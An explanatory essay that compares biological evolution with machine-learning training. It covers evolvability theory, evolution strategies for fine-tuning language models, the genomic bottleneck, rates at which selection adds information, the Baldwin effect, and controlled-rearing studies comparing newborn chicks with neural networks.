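All this mathematics assumes that a small change affects the score. In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) developed a formal theory of which abilities selection can produce through such changes.

He considers a cell that has to respond to the presence or absence of *n* proteins, for example by making another protein. For each situation *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the best response and *r*(*x*) the response of the cell's present circuit. Both are +1 for "make it" and −1 for "don't". If *D*(*x*) is the probability of the situation, the circuit's performance is

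performance = sum over all *x* of *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

In Valiant's model of evolution, a circuit's performance is the probability of a right response minus the probability of a wrong one. Selection acts only on this total, without any record of which situations went badly. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if mutation and selection can reliably get close to the best response from any starting circuit, with a feasible population size and number of generations. These may grow like *n*² or *n*³, for instance, but not like 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of inputs.

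Some useful functions can evolve this way. Suppose the cell should respond only when proteins 1 and 4 are both present. A mutation can add a protein to the circuit's list of requirements, remove one, or swap one for another. With *n* proteins, that gives about *n*² variants to try at each step. Valiant proves that if all combinations of proteins are equally common, selection can find the right list through improvements large enough to detect.

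Parity functions, which require the cell to respond only when an odd number of proteins from some hidden set are present, do not qualify. If all combinations are equally common, a circuit that uses the wrong set is right exactly half the time, even if only one protein is wrong. Every wrong set therefore scores 0, so selection cannot favour one over another until the right one turns up by chance. With 50 proteins there are about a million billion possible sets. A learner that could inspect individual cases and do algebra would usually need only slightly more than 50 cases to find the right one.

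The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent has a clear advantage over selection. Valiant derives it from a limit on all learners that use only statistics about their examples, and gradient descent is such a learner when it averages the gradient over a very large set of examples. The limit also doesn't apply to the animals that selection produces, since an animal with a memory can learn from particular experiences. Valiant suggests that complex organisms evolved in a series of stages, each of which made a new target reachable. If he is right, a path of small, detectable improvements led to every evolved capacity, which is mildly encouraging for engineers who hope to reach the same capacity by gradual training.

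### Tuning language models with 30 copies

Evolution strategies have worked on large language models, although the cosine formula implies that they should fail at that scale. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used them to adjust every parameter of models with up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 mutated copies at each step. Earlier projects had used 10,000 or more copies for far smaller networks. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses gradients. GRPO's gradient estimates are also noisy, because they are based on the scores of sampled answers.

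The cosine is as small as the formula predicts. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that with 30 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement. But irrelevant movement does harm only where the score curves downwards. In their model of the process, the expected loss from it in one step is

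α² × (sum of the curvatures in all directions) / 2*N*

where α is the step size. If only 10,000 directions are curved, the loss is the same whether the network has 10,000 parameters or seven billion. A larger population reduces the loss, but once it is small there is little left to gain. When Dailey and colleagues repeated single updates with populations of different sizes, the average improvement levelled off at around 30 copies.

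Other work suggests that most small changes to a trained language model's parameters have little effect on its performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) says that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region of good parameter settings, where a few directions of change account for most of the possible improvement on a task. It also cites an experiment by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters.

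Dailey and colleagues also found that the original kept improving even though, for much of the training, all 30 copies did worse than it did. Whitelam and colleagues' stricter program would have rejected all 30 mutations. With billions of parameters, random mutations of a given σ have almost the same length, so curvature lowers all the scores by a similar amount. The remaining differences still indicate which mutations point in a useful direction. Dailey and colleagues' program adds the changes from copies that did better than average, subtracts those from copies that did worse, and moves the original in the resulting direction by much less than the length of a mutation. When they followed only the best copy's direction, in a step of the usual size, the model improved less.

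The method is therefore less like natural selection than its name suggests. No animal inherits a weighted average of every mutation in its generation, with the harmful ones reversed. Sexual reproduction lets selection combine helpful variants from different individuals, but each offspring gets genes from only two parents, and many of those genes may be harmful.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) measured the irrelevant movement directly in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They used evolution strategies to train a four-billion-parameter model on four tasks in sequence, with 100 steps per task. If nearly all the movement is a random walk, the model's distance from its starting point after *T* steps should be α√(*Tn*/*N*), where α is the step size, *n* is the number of parameters and *N* is the population size. With their settings, the formula predicts about 87 after the first task and 173 after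 the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8. When the tasks were trained separately, a longer run of evolution strategies was more accurate than GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

After the four tasks, the extra movement had lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 3.7 points, while the GRPO version's score had risen by 0.8. On a test of following instructions, however, the model trained with evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and the GRPO version lost 1.3. *Hyper-ES* (2026) treats the accumulated drift as a source of instability and confines the search to a small set of directions built from ones that reduce the error.

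Fewer than 30 copies can work. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, obtained improvements with only two after changing how the program processed scores, though they don't think two will always be enough. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining needs large populations, although Dailey and colleagues trained a small image network from random parameters with 16 copies. But in the language-model experiments, gradient descent had already done most of the training before the mutations began.

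### Where each mapping holds

Karpathy's mapping is right that pretraining, like evolution, provides a starting point for later learning, but it fails on where that starting point comes from. Pretraining imitates the writing of people who had already evolved, grown up and gone to school, while evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate. Karpathy also suspects that pretrained models rely too much on the facts they have learned. He would like to remove much of this knowledge and keep the general problem-solving methods, which would bring the model closer to Patel's picture of evolution as a source of learning methods.

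Buckman's mapping captures the contrast between a slow process that leaves lasting changes and a fast one that builds on it. Patel roughly measures this contrast in Meta's language model Llama 3. Its 70 billion parameters store about 0.07 bits per fragment of training text, while its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per fragment of input, about 35 million times as much. This exaggerates the contrast because it measures storage rather than what the model has learned. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 fragments, so each fragment carries at most 17 bits of information, far less than the 320 kilobytes it takes up in working memory.

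The mapping works less well for the details of either process. Evolution does not compress our ancestors' sensory experience into DNA, as Buckman puts it, because selection depends only on who left offspring. A model loses what it learned in context once the input is gone, whereas people keep much of what they learn for decades. Buckman also concedes that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby, and that large models have more parameters than human DNA has units.

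Amodei's intermediate position avoids these mismatches, but it leaves open how much of pretraining to count as evolution, and that choice could change any comparison of training data. Patel raised another difficulty by asking why companies spend so much on reinforcement learning to teach models particular office programs if trained models learn so well from their input. Amodei replied that the purpose is to train on enough varied tasks for the model to generalise to new ones, as happened earlier with text.

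Byrnes's mapping best describes who designs the learning process, since engineers choose the network's structure and its learning rule. But a newborn zebra is much better prepared for the world than an untrained network, so program code is a poor match for what the genome provides. Gradient descent has also produced in-context learning, a way of learning that no engineer wrote. Byrnes acknowledged this possible exception in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, but doubted that it would be enough for human-level AI. By 2026 Amodei was describing models as very good at learning within inputs of a million text fragments, which makes the exception harder to dismiss.

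## How much of an animal's ability can its genome carry?

Karpathy likens pretraining to evolution, whereas Byrnes likens the genome to the program code that exists before training starts. Byrnes's comparison seems the better one on size, because the genome is far too small to list the connections in a large brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Erdil and Patel use it to argue that evolution cannot have done for animals what training does for a network's parameters. Zador starts from much the same numbers but concludes that most animal behaviour is innate.

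### Comparing the genome with the brain's wiring

Each of the human genome's 3.1 billion or so units, called base pairs, is one of four kinds, so two bits are enough to record it:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes (MB)

Zador assumes that the human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a list that names the target of every connection needs

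10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes (TB)

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if the genome described only the brain. The list also leaves out the strength of each connection, though Zador thinks that would add only a few bits per connection. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the list for the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer layer, would take up about 260 TB.

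A genome can hold the full wiring diagram of a small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection takes 302², or about 91,000 bits. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the worm's genome could hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of the human one. Forty human genomes would hold 31 gigabytes (GB), which is still about 15,000 times too little for the list. He suspects that a tight limit on what the genome can hold may even be useful, because it favours general rules over details.

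Published figures for the size of the human genome differ, mostly because writers use a different number of bits per base pair. Erdil gives 400 MB, which is roughly one bit for each of the three billion base pairs. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) gives 3 GB, or one byte per base pair, as in a text file. *AI Learning Efficiency* gives about 700 MB, which is close to two bits per base pair. Even at 3 GB, the wiring list would be 150,000 times too long, so the argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

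Patel adds that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, which would be 8 to 16 MB. That figure understates how much of the genome matters for the brain, because the rest includes the switches that control when and where each gene is active, and a growing brain relies on them.

### What the limit rules out

Zador thinks the genome stores rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. These rules can be very short. The rule "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size, and real brains seem to repeat similar circuits many times.

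Zador nevertheless thinks that such rules can pass on detailed behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When a mother of one species raises pups of another, the pups still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador also argues that selection should favour inborn skill. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, while another starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning is worth the delay only if it eventually leads to better performance, for instance because the surroundings change too quickly for evolution to follow.

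Erdil reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the genome has room only for the brain's general design, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, so evolution is more like a search for good ways to design and train networks than the training of one network. Patel argues that a genome could never store the largest AI models, which take up terabytes. He thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters (settings engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers) and good loss functions (formulas for the error that training reduces).

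Erdil and Patel conclude more than the arithmetic supports. A genome of 6.2 × 10⁹ bits has at most 2 to the power of 6.2 × 10⁹ possible versions, so it can specify at most that many different brains. There are about 2 to the power of 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible wirings, so almost any wiring chosen at random is impossible to inherit. But skilled brains are not wired at random, and a wiring can be inherited if a much shorter description is enough to generate it. The first trillion digits of π look random, yet a program of a few lines can print them. To show that animals don't inherit trained circuits, Erdil and Patel would need evidence that those circuits can't be compressed.

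The size of a model's file is not good evidence of how much information its abilities require, because it measures storage rather than the shortest description that would do the same job. A genome's 775 MB is also not a trivial amount. At four bits per parameter, it could hold a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, although a genome also has to describe the whole body.

The arithmetic behind Zador's conclusion shows that there must be rules, but not that short rules can produce a particular skill. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, acknowledge that the simple rules known from studies of development can produce repeated circuits in the eye or the visual cortex, but not a spider's ability to make a web.

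Some knowledge could not be inherited however large the genome was. *AI Learning Efficiency* points out that genes don't vary with the language people speak, so anything we inherit about language has to suit all languages equally. Pretraining, by contrast, can give a model the vocabulary of a particular language.

### How quickly selection adds information

The genome's capacity is only an upper limit on what an animal inherits, because selection has to put the information there. If selection favours one particular base pair at each of *n* places in the genome, strongly enough that nearly every animal has it, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, count this as 2*n* bits of information. Places where selection favours no particular base pair add nothing to the count, since they would probably have turned out differently if evolution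 had run again under the same conditions. Much of the human genome is random to some degree in this sense, so Hledík and colleagues think it probably contains far less than the six billion bits it has room for.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, made an early estimate of the rate at which selection adds information to the genome. If a gene variant starts in one genome in 1,000 and spreads to all of them, selection has brought about something that had a 1 in 1,000 probability by chance, which amounts to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. As the variant spreads, animals without it leave fewer offspring, and Kimura showed that the information gained is proportional to this loss of fitness. He estimated the loss at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.199/ln 2, or about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could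 complete one such replacement roughly every 35 generations. He put the total for the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period at around 10⁸ bits, or 12 MB.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, popularised a similar limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and only two breed, selection has kept one in eight, which amounts to 3 bits of information. He puts the figure for mammals at about 1 bit per generation, and treats that as a maximum because selection doesn't reliably remove the least fit.

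Sex allows selection to add information faster than 1 bit per generation. The physicist David MacKay showed that a species gains information more quickly when its members mix their genes than when each offspring copies a single parent. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* places this result in the history of the subject. Suppose 10,000 genes each have a good and a bad variant, equally common, and fitness depends on how many good ones an animal has. The average is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents have about 40 more good variants than the average animal, and on average their offspring do too. Mating also shuffles the variants into new combinations, some of them better than either parent's, so selection can repeat the process. In a large population, nearly every animal would have all 10,000 good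 variants after about 200 generations, compared with 10,000 generations at 1 bit per generation.

The example is generous to selection, since every gene contributes separately to fitness and no animal dies through bad luck. Hledík and colleagues prove a limit that covers a much wider range of cases:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the size of the population, and *C* measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In a sexual population of 10,000 whose relative fitness has a standard deviation of 10%, *C* is at most about 0.014 bits, so the limit is about 290 bits per generation. This limit covers all of selection's effects on the population's make-up, and the information in a typical genome cannot exceed it.

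These estimates range from a fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits per generation, so they don't establish how much of the genome's 775 MB selection has determined. If Kimura was roughly right, selection has determined closer to 12 MB, and the wiring list is tens of millions of times too long, not 600,000 times. The estimates also imply that very little of what animals experience could affect the genome, which qualifies Zador's remark that evolution succeeds because it can draw on the lives of quadrillions of animals.

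### How learning can help selection search

In the example with 10,000 genes, each good variant helps a little on its own. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the opposite case, in which a set of genes is useless until it is complete, to test the Baldwin effect. James Mark Baldwin and Conwy Lloyd Morgan both published the idea in 1896. According to this idea, learning can influence evolution even though parents don't pass on what they have learned, because selection favours individuals that start out closer to what they must learn.

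Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (it is set by learning). Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible networks helps the organism to reproduce, and a network with 19 correct connections is no more useful than one with none. During its life, the organism tries random settings for its ? connections and keeps them if they produce the right network. Its offspring inherit the ? genes but not the settings it found.

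Suppose one organism has ten correct genes and ten question marks, while another has 15 correct genes and five question marks. The first needs 1,024 attempts on average to find the right network, and the second needs 32. The second therefore benefits from the network for more of its life and leaves more offspring, although neither was born with it. An organism with even one wrong gene can never find the right network. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

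The simulated population found the solution after producing far fewer than a million organisms when they could learn, but never found it when they couldn't. Even if an organism got all 20 right genes by luck, it would almost certainly mate with one that didn't have them all, and their offspring would lose the combination. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that, without learning, a perfect organism has on average fewer than one perfect offspring.

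However, selection left part of the network to be learned. Once only a few question marks remain, an organism needs just a few attempts to find the right settings, so fixing the last connections genetically gives little advantage. An evolved capacity may therefore keep a learned part indefinitely, even if the right answer never changes.

Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme, all-or-nothing problem, and they say that learning helps evolution little where selection can already advance by small improvements. Nobody knows how common all-or-nothing problems are in nature. Hinton and Nowlan also assume that the organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. This ability has to evolve first, and without it learning would not help selection.

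### A small network that writes a larger one

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce a network that already has a skill. They used a small network, representing the genome, to write the parameters of a larger one, representing the brain. Each unit in the larger network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that neurons carry on their surfaces. The small network takes the labels of two units and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of units produces the whole larger network.

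Each round of training begins by training the large network on the task for a while by gradient descent. The small network then learns to reproduce the large network's new parameters as closely as it can, and its output influences the parameters with which the large network starts the next round. After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues used the small network to generate the large network's parameters, then tested the large network without further training.

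| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before practice | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten digits** | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| **Handwritten digits** | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| **Small colour photographs** | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| **Small colour photographs** | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Both tasks have ten possible answers, so guessing gets 10% right. When the researchers shuffled the parameters of a digit-reading network, its score fell to 10%, which shows that the arrangement of the connections mattered and not just their general range of strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold started out playing almost as well as a fully trained one.

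These ratios partly reflect how oversized the original networks were. A network with no hidden layer needs only 7,850 parameters to read about 92% of the digits correctly, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy. The brain would need 600,000-fold compression, well beyond anything in the experiment. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method scales well because the labels lengthen very slowly as the network grows. Ten bits can label about 1,000 units, and 37 can label 10¹¹. A small description can therefore generate a network the size of a brain, but this doesn't show that the network could do anything useful.

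The compressed networks inherited a higher starting level of performance, but from there they improved at the same rate as an ordinary network that had reached that level through training.

Results on new tasks were mixed. A network that inherited the ability to read digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random parameters. Inheritance helped more when a network trained on photographs had to learn to read house numbers. Copying the fully trained photograph network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version did just as well with 92 times fewer numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the compressed version did better than the copy, getting half the house numbers right after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than a random start.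 The early layers of an image network mostly detect simple features that many tasks share, so it makes sense that they were more useful to inherit than the last ones.

Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah ran. The reward was for moving fast with little effort, and ordinary networks often earned it by tumbling or by sliding along on their backs. With only 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran conventionally. When the researchers then increased gravity by half, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than an uncompressed network that had to unlearn tumbling or sliding.

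All this weakens the inference from the genome's size to what animals inherit. In these experiments the "genome" does store a trained network in a very condensed form, but only because the parameters that the large network learns feed back into the small one. Animals have no such route from brain to genes. Hinton and Nowlan explain that one would be hard to build even in principle, because it would require working out which changes to the genes would lead, through development and learning, to the new wiring. The experiments show that some skilled networks have short descriptions, but not whether natural selection could find them.

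### Learning faster without starting better

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) evolved networks without letting offspring directly inherit what their parents had learned. In each generation, their program trains every network by gradient descent and then scores it. The three best networks become parents, and their offspring receive the parameters the parents had before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore acts on how well a network does after learning, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

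The main task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Networks trained for 100 epochs per generation, where an epoch is one pass through the facts. A network with random parameters needed 1,597 epochs on average to become more than 99% accurate. After 4,000 generations of selection, a network needed 148. But before training, the evolved networks' error was as high as the first generation's, or higher.

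A second task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. After 2,000 generations, the evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 time steps before any practice, compared with 7 for an untrained network and the maximum of 1,000 for networks trained by ordinary methods. It chose the same direction, left or right, as the successful networks more often than chance would explain, which Midler and Vazquez take as a sign of hidden learning. They measured faster learning only on the task with plants and animals.

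eLife published the work with its reviews in August 2026, calling it useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison in which a single network trains briefly, receives random changes and trains again, without selection. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from selection. The same reviewer doubted that evolution could pass on a full set of parameters with any precision. The genomic bottleneck supports this objection, because the experiment's "genome" is exactly as large as its "brain".

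The second reviewer thought the method had largely been invented before, and objected to the claim that earlier models let offspring inherit what their parents had learned. The claim is false for Hinton and Nowlan's model, where offspring inherit the ? genes still open. The reviewer also suspected that the result depends heavily on the settings. With enough practice in each generation, the method would become ordinary training, and with none it would become ordinary selection, both of which improve performance. A network that needs 148 epochs will look untrained if the program stops it at 100.

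It is also unclear why the evolved networks learn so fast. The second reviewer guesses that selection had pushed the networks' internal responses to different plants and animals far apart, regardless of which ones are alike. Gradient descent would then only have to attach the right facts to each response, which is a much easier problem.

Midler and Vazquez's networks learned faster but started no better, probably because their program never rewarded a network for what it could do before practice. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the small network to copy a finished one, which probably explains why they got a better start without faster learning. Natural selection favors both a good start and fast learning, since an animal has to survive while it is still learning.

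As with the two learners watching the ball and cups, the tenfold difference in the amount of practice came from what the networks started with, not from a better learning rule. Evolving that better start took 4,000 generations of 100 networks each, or 40 million epochs of practice in total, and saved about 1,450 epochs at the end.

### Are reward functions evolution's main gift?

Adam Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, suggests in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that evolution built many specialised reward and loss functions, which teach different parts of the brain different things at different ages. AI models, by contrast, usually learn from a simple measure of error, such as how well they predict the next fragment of text. Patel remarks that a reward function can be a single line of computer code,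 so even a thousand of them would fit easily into a genome.

Marblestone relies on a theory of Byrnes's that divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts life with a general learning algorithm and little knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains inborn reactions and has its own crude senses. If something small and dark scuttles towards you, the Steering Subsystem makes you flinch without needing any idea of a spider. Part of the Learning Subsystem then learns to predict the flinch from whatever came before it. Because that part has access to everything else you have learned, it can come to react to the word "spider", or to a friend's warning that there is one on your back. In this way, things that were absent from our evolutionary past can come to trigger an inborn reaction.

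Marblestone's main evidence is that surveys of the mouse brain have found many more cell types in the steering regions than in the cortex. He argues that inborn circuits need distinct cell types so that each neuron can recognise its proper partners by the molecules they carry. A region that learns its connections can work with a few types, repeated many times. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation also offers him some support, because an organism must be able to recognise success before learning can guide its evolution. They suggest that some traits now genetically fixed may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach.

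The cell types show that the steering regions have a lot of specific wiring, but they don't show that the wiring computes rewards, because the same regions also regulate breathing, heart rate and body temperature. Marblestone says that researchers don't yet know how all these cells are connected or what the circuits do, and he calls his view a hunch. He wants neuroscientists to map an entire mouse brain to find out.

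One of Patel's objections was that a reward for avoiding spiders can be specified briefly only if something else has already detected the spider, so the Steering Subsystem needs an inherited visual system and other senses. Marblestone agreed, and said this was another reason to expect much of the genome's information about the brain to specify that subsystem. But an inherited visual system is the kind of ready-made circuit Zador has in mind, so the two views are closer than they first appear.

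Patel also wondered whether the brain's advantage lies in how it represents sights, sounds and words rather than in its rewards. He suggested that the cortex itself may have improved, too. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that primates gain more neurons than rodents do as brain weight increases. Marblestone allowed that the cortex's design may have changed, but he leans towards thinking that its potential was already there and that new social instincts made it worth enlarging.

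Shuvaev and colleagues stopped the simulated cheetah from tumbling by compressing its network, without changing its reward function. This is a small piece of evidence against giving rewards most of the credit. An engineer who saw only the improved running might have attributed it to a better reward.

A reward function cannot explain what an animal does before it has had time to learn from rewards. A zebra foal that stands within minutes of birth must have inherited much of the necessary wiring. Marblestone can account for this by attributing the foal's first steps to the Steering Subsystem, but then the foal has inherited working circuits for movement as well as goals for learning.

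## What can newborn animals do, and can networks learn the same from the same experience?

Most abilities of young animals are harder to classify as inherited or learned than a foal's first steps, because an animal begins to learn as soon as it can see and move. Domestic chicks are unusually useful for separating the two because they walk on the day they hatch and can live without a parent. Researchers can therefore control everything a chick sees from the start, and then train a neural network on nearly the same images.

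### Behaviour at birth

Precocial newborns such as chicks and turtles have many inborn biases that help them survive, according to a model that Queen Mary University of London described in February 2026. Fixed-action patterns, or set sequences of movements, are usually strong and hard to change through experience, while early preferences are weaker and more flexible. For instance, chicks prefer things that move upwards, and *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* looks for the basis of this preference in the brains of two birds.

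In its first few days, a chick imprints on something it sees, normally its mother, becoming attached to it and staying close. The chick inherits this tendency but has to learn what its mother looks like. In a bare chamber, it will imprint on a shape on a screen.

Human babies are far less capable at birth. They can't follow anyone, and they see a blurred world with little colour. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2026) suggests that this poor vision may be an advantage. It describes networks that learned from video that began grey and blurred and gradually gained colour and detail, and concludes that such a start makes vision more robust.

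### Separating innate ability, maturation and learning

An ability that appears after birth may come from maturation rather than learning. Maturation is development of the brain and body that comes with age and doesn't depend on any particular experience.

A deprivation study withholds an experience from which an animal might learn an ability. If the ability appears anyway, the animal didn't learn it from that experience. If the ability doesn't appear, the result is harder to interpret, because the animal may have needed the experience to learn it, or the deprivation may have harmed the animal's brain. Controlled rearing goes further by giving different groups different experiences. If the groups are the same age, maturation can't explain a difference in their abilities.

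Few animals are suitable for experiments that control what a newborn sees. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (2015) explains that newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons all need a caregiver, and they could learn about objects from seeing the caregiver.

Studies of chicks have found evidence for both inheritance and learning. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where objects never hid one another. The chicks still passed tests of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. They can't have learned this by watching objects disappear behind others and reappear.

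Recognising objects, by contrast, depends on what a chick has seen. In the three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects*, each chick grew up with a single virtual object, shown either with surface features or as a line drawing. Only the chicks raised with surface features learned to recognise their object.

### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

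In 2013 Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, published an experiment with 35 chicks. His group has since used it to compare chicks with networks. Each chick hatched in darkness and was moved, still in darkness, to its own white chamber with two screens. During the first week, it saw only one object, a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, the screens showed two objects for 20 minutes in every hour. One was the familiar object, seen from the original range of angles or from one of 11 new ranges. The other was an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time beside the familiar object.

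*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on familiar views and 69% on new ones, where chance is 50%. The unfamiliar object always appeared from the angles at which the chick had seen its own object, so on most trials it was closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had grown up seeing. A chick that only compared images this way would usually have gone to the wrong screen.

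Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. For each of the four versions of the chick's first week (two objects, each seen from the front or the side), a virtual agent moved around the chamber at random and recorded 10,000 images. The team then trained convolutional networks on these images without labels. The most successful methods made two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trained the network to represent both copies with similar numbers.

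To test a network, the researchers froze its parameters and added a readout, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last layer. The sign of the sum indicates which of the two objects is in the picture. They trained the readout on labelled pictures from some ranges of angles and tested it on the others. Every method did at least as well as the chicks when the readout was trained on ten ranges, and the best methods still did about as well as the chicks when it was trained on only one or two.

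Convolutional networks start with a useful prior, because they apply the same small detectors all over an image. A vision transformer lacks this prior and learns from data how to combine patches of the image. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained transformers on 80,000 images for each version of the chamber. Instead of using labels, they taught the networks to represent frames from the same 0.3 seconds similarly. The transformers matched or beat the chicks, but did moderately worse than convolutional networks.

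### How much did the networks learn?

A network's design and readout can contribute to its score. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this contribution by testing convolutional networks before and after training.

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **4 layers, learning from time** | 52.5% | 77.2% |
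| **10 layers, learning from altered copies** | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| **34 layers, learning from altered copies** | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored higher than the chicks' 69% before it was trained on any images from the chamber, so a score above the chicks' isn't evidence that a network has learned to see. The four-layer network's improvement is much better evidence, since it started close to chance and gained 25 points.

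The untrained network did so well partly because its readout had labels. In the main version of the test, the readout learned from labelled pictures of both objects in 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. A chick saw one object from one range during its first week, with no labels. Pandey and colleagues argue that the readout adds no information to the network and only measures how well its internal representation separates the two objects. But a chick also has to use its own representation to tell the objects apart and choose a screen.

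They therefore ran a second test without labels. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the original images from the network's output, and counted an object as recognised if the decoder reconstructed it with less error than the unfamiliar one. The convolutional network and three of four transformers passed. However, the comparison for each passing network used about 4,800 pictures, enough to make even a small difference statistically significant. The published statistics imply that the difference for the convolutional network was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a random picture of the unfamiliar object would have a larger error than a random picture of the familiar one about 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

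This isn't directly comparable with the chicks' 69% either. A chick has 20 minutes to look at both screens, and its score also depends on how much it wants to be near its object. Even a chick that recognises the object perfectly may score lower because it leaves to eat.

### Are chicks less "data hungry"?

Many researchers had judged networks to be inefficient learners because networks need thousands or millions of labelled images to recognise objects, while a chick needs only one object. Pandey and colleagues reply that one object can provide a great many images. If a brain takes in a new image every tenth of a second, as some neuroscientists suggest, a chick that is awake half the time receives about three million in its first week. It would receive 80,000, the number in the larger training sets, in a little over two waking hours.

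By that count, the networks needed fewer distinct images than the chicks received. But nobody knows how few the chicks needed, because every chick in the experiment had the full week. The networks also went through their images many times. A hundred passes through 80,000 images is eight million presentations, more than the chick's three million. Repeating images adds computation but no new experience, so it doesn't by itself make the networks less sample-efficient. It is less clear whether altered copies count as new experience, because an engineer who recolours images at random is adding the information that an object can change colour and still be the same object.

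The results refute the general claim that a network can't learn to recognise an object from new angles without seeing thousands of kinds of object, but they don't show that a network learns as efficiently as a chick, partly because the test is easy. Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on the same number of frames from head cameras worn by adults in everyday surroundings. Seven of 11 types of network did better than the same types trained on frames from the chamber, two did worse and two showed no clear difference. Overall, the two groups scored at similar levels. If training on an ordinary, varied visual world adds so little to the score, the test can't measure much of what networks learn from it.

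In 2013 Wood took the chicks' success as evidence of inborn mechanisms for recognising objects. He and his colleagues now think chicks are instead born with a general ability to learn from images that follow one another in time. The networks show that such an ability could be enough for this task, but not that chicks rely on it.

### What the simulation supplied

The virtual agent gave its networks very good pictures. In 2021 the researchers deleted every image that didn't contain an object. In the later experiments the agent crossed the chamber while looking at the object, then stopped and turned its head 30 degrees each way around three axes. A chick has to find the object, decide to look at it and control its own head.

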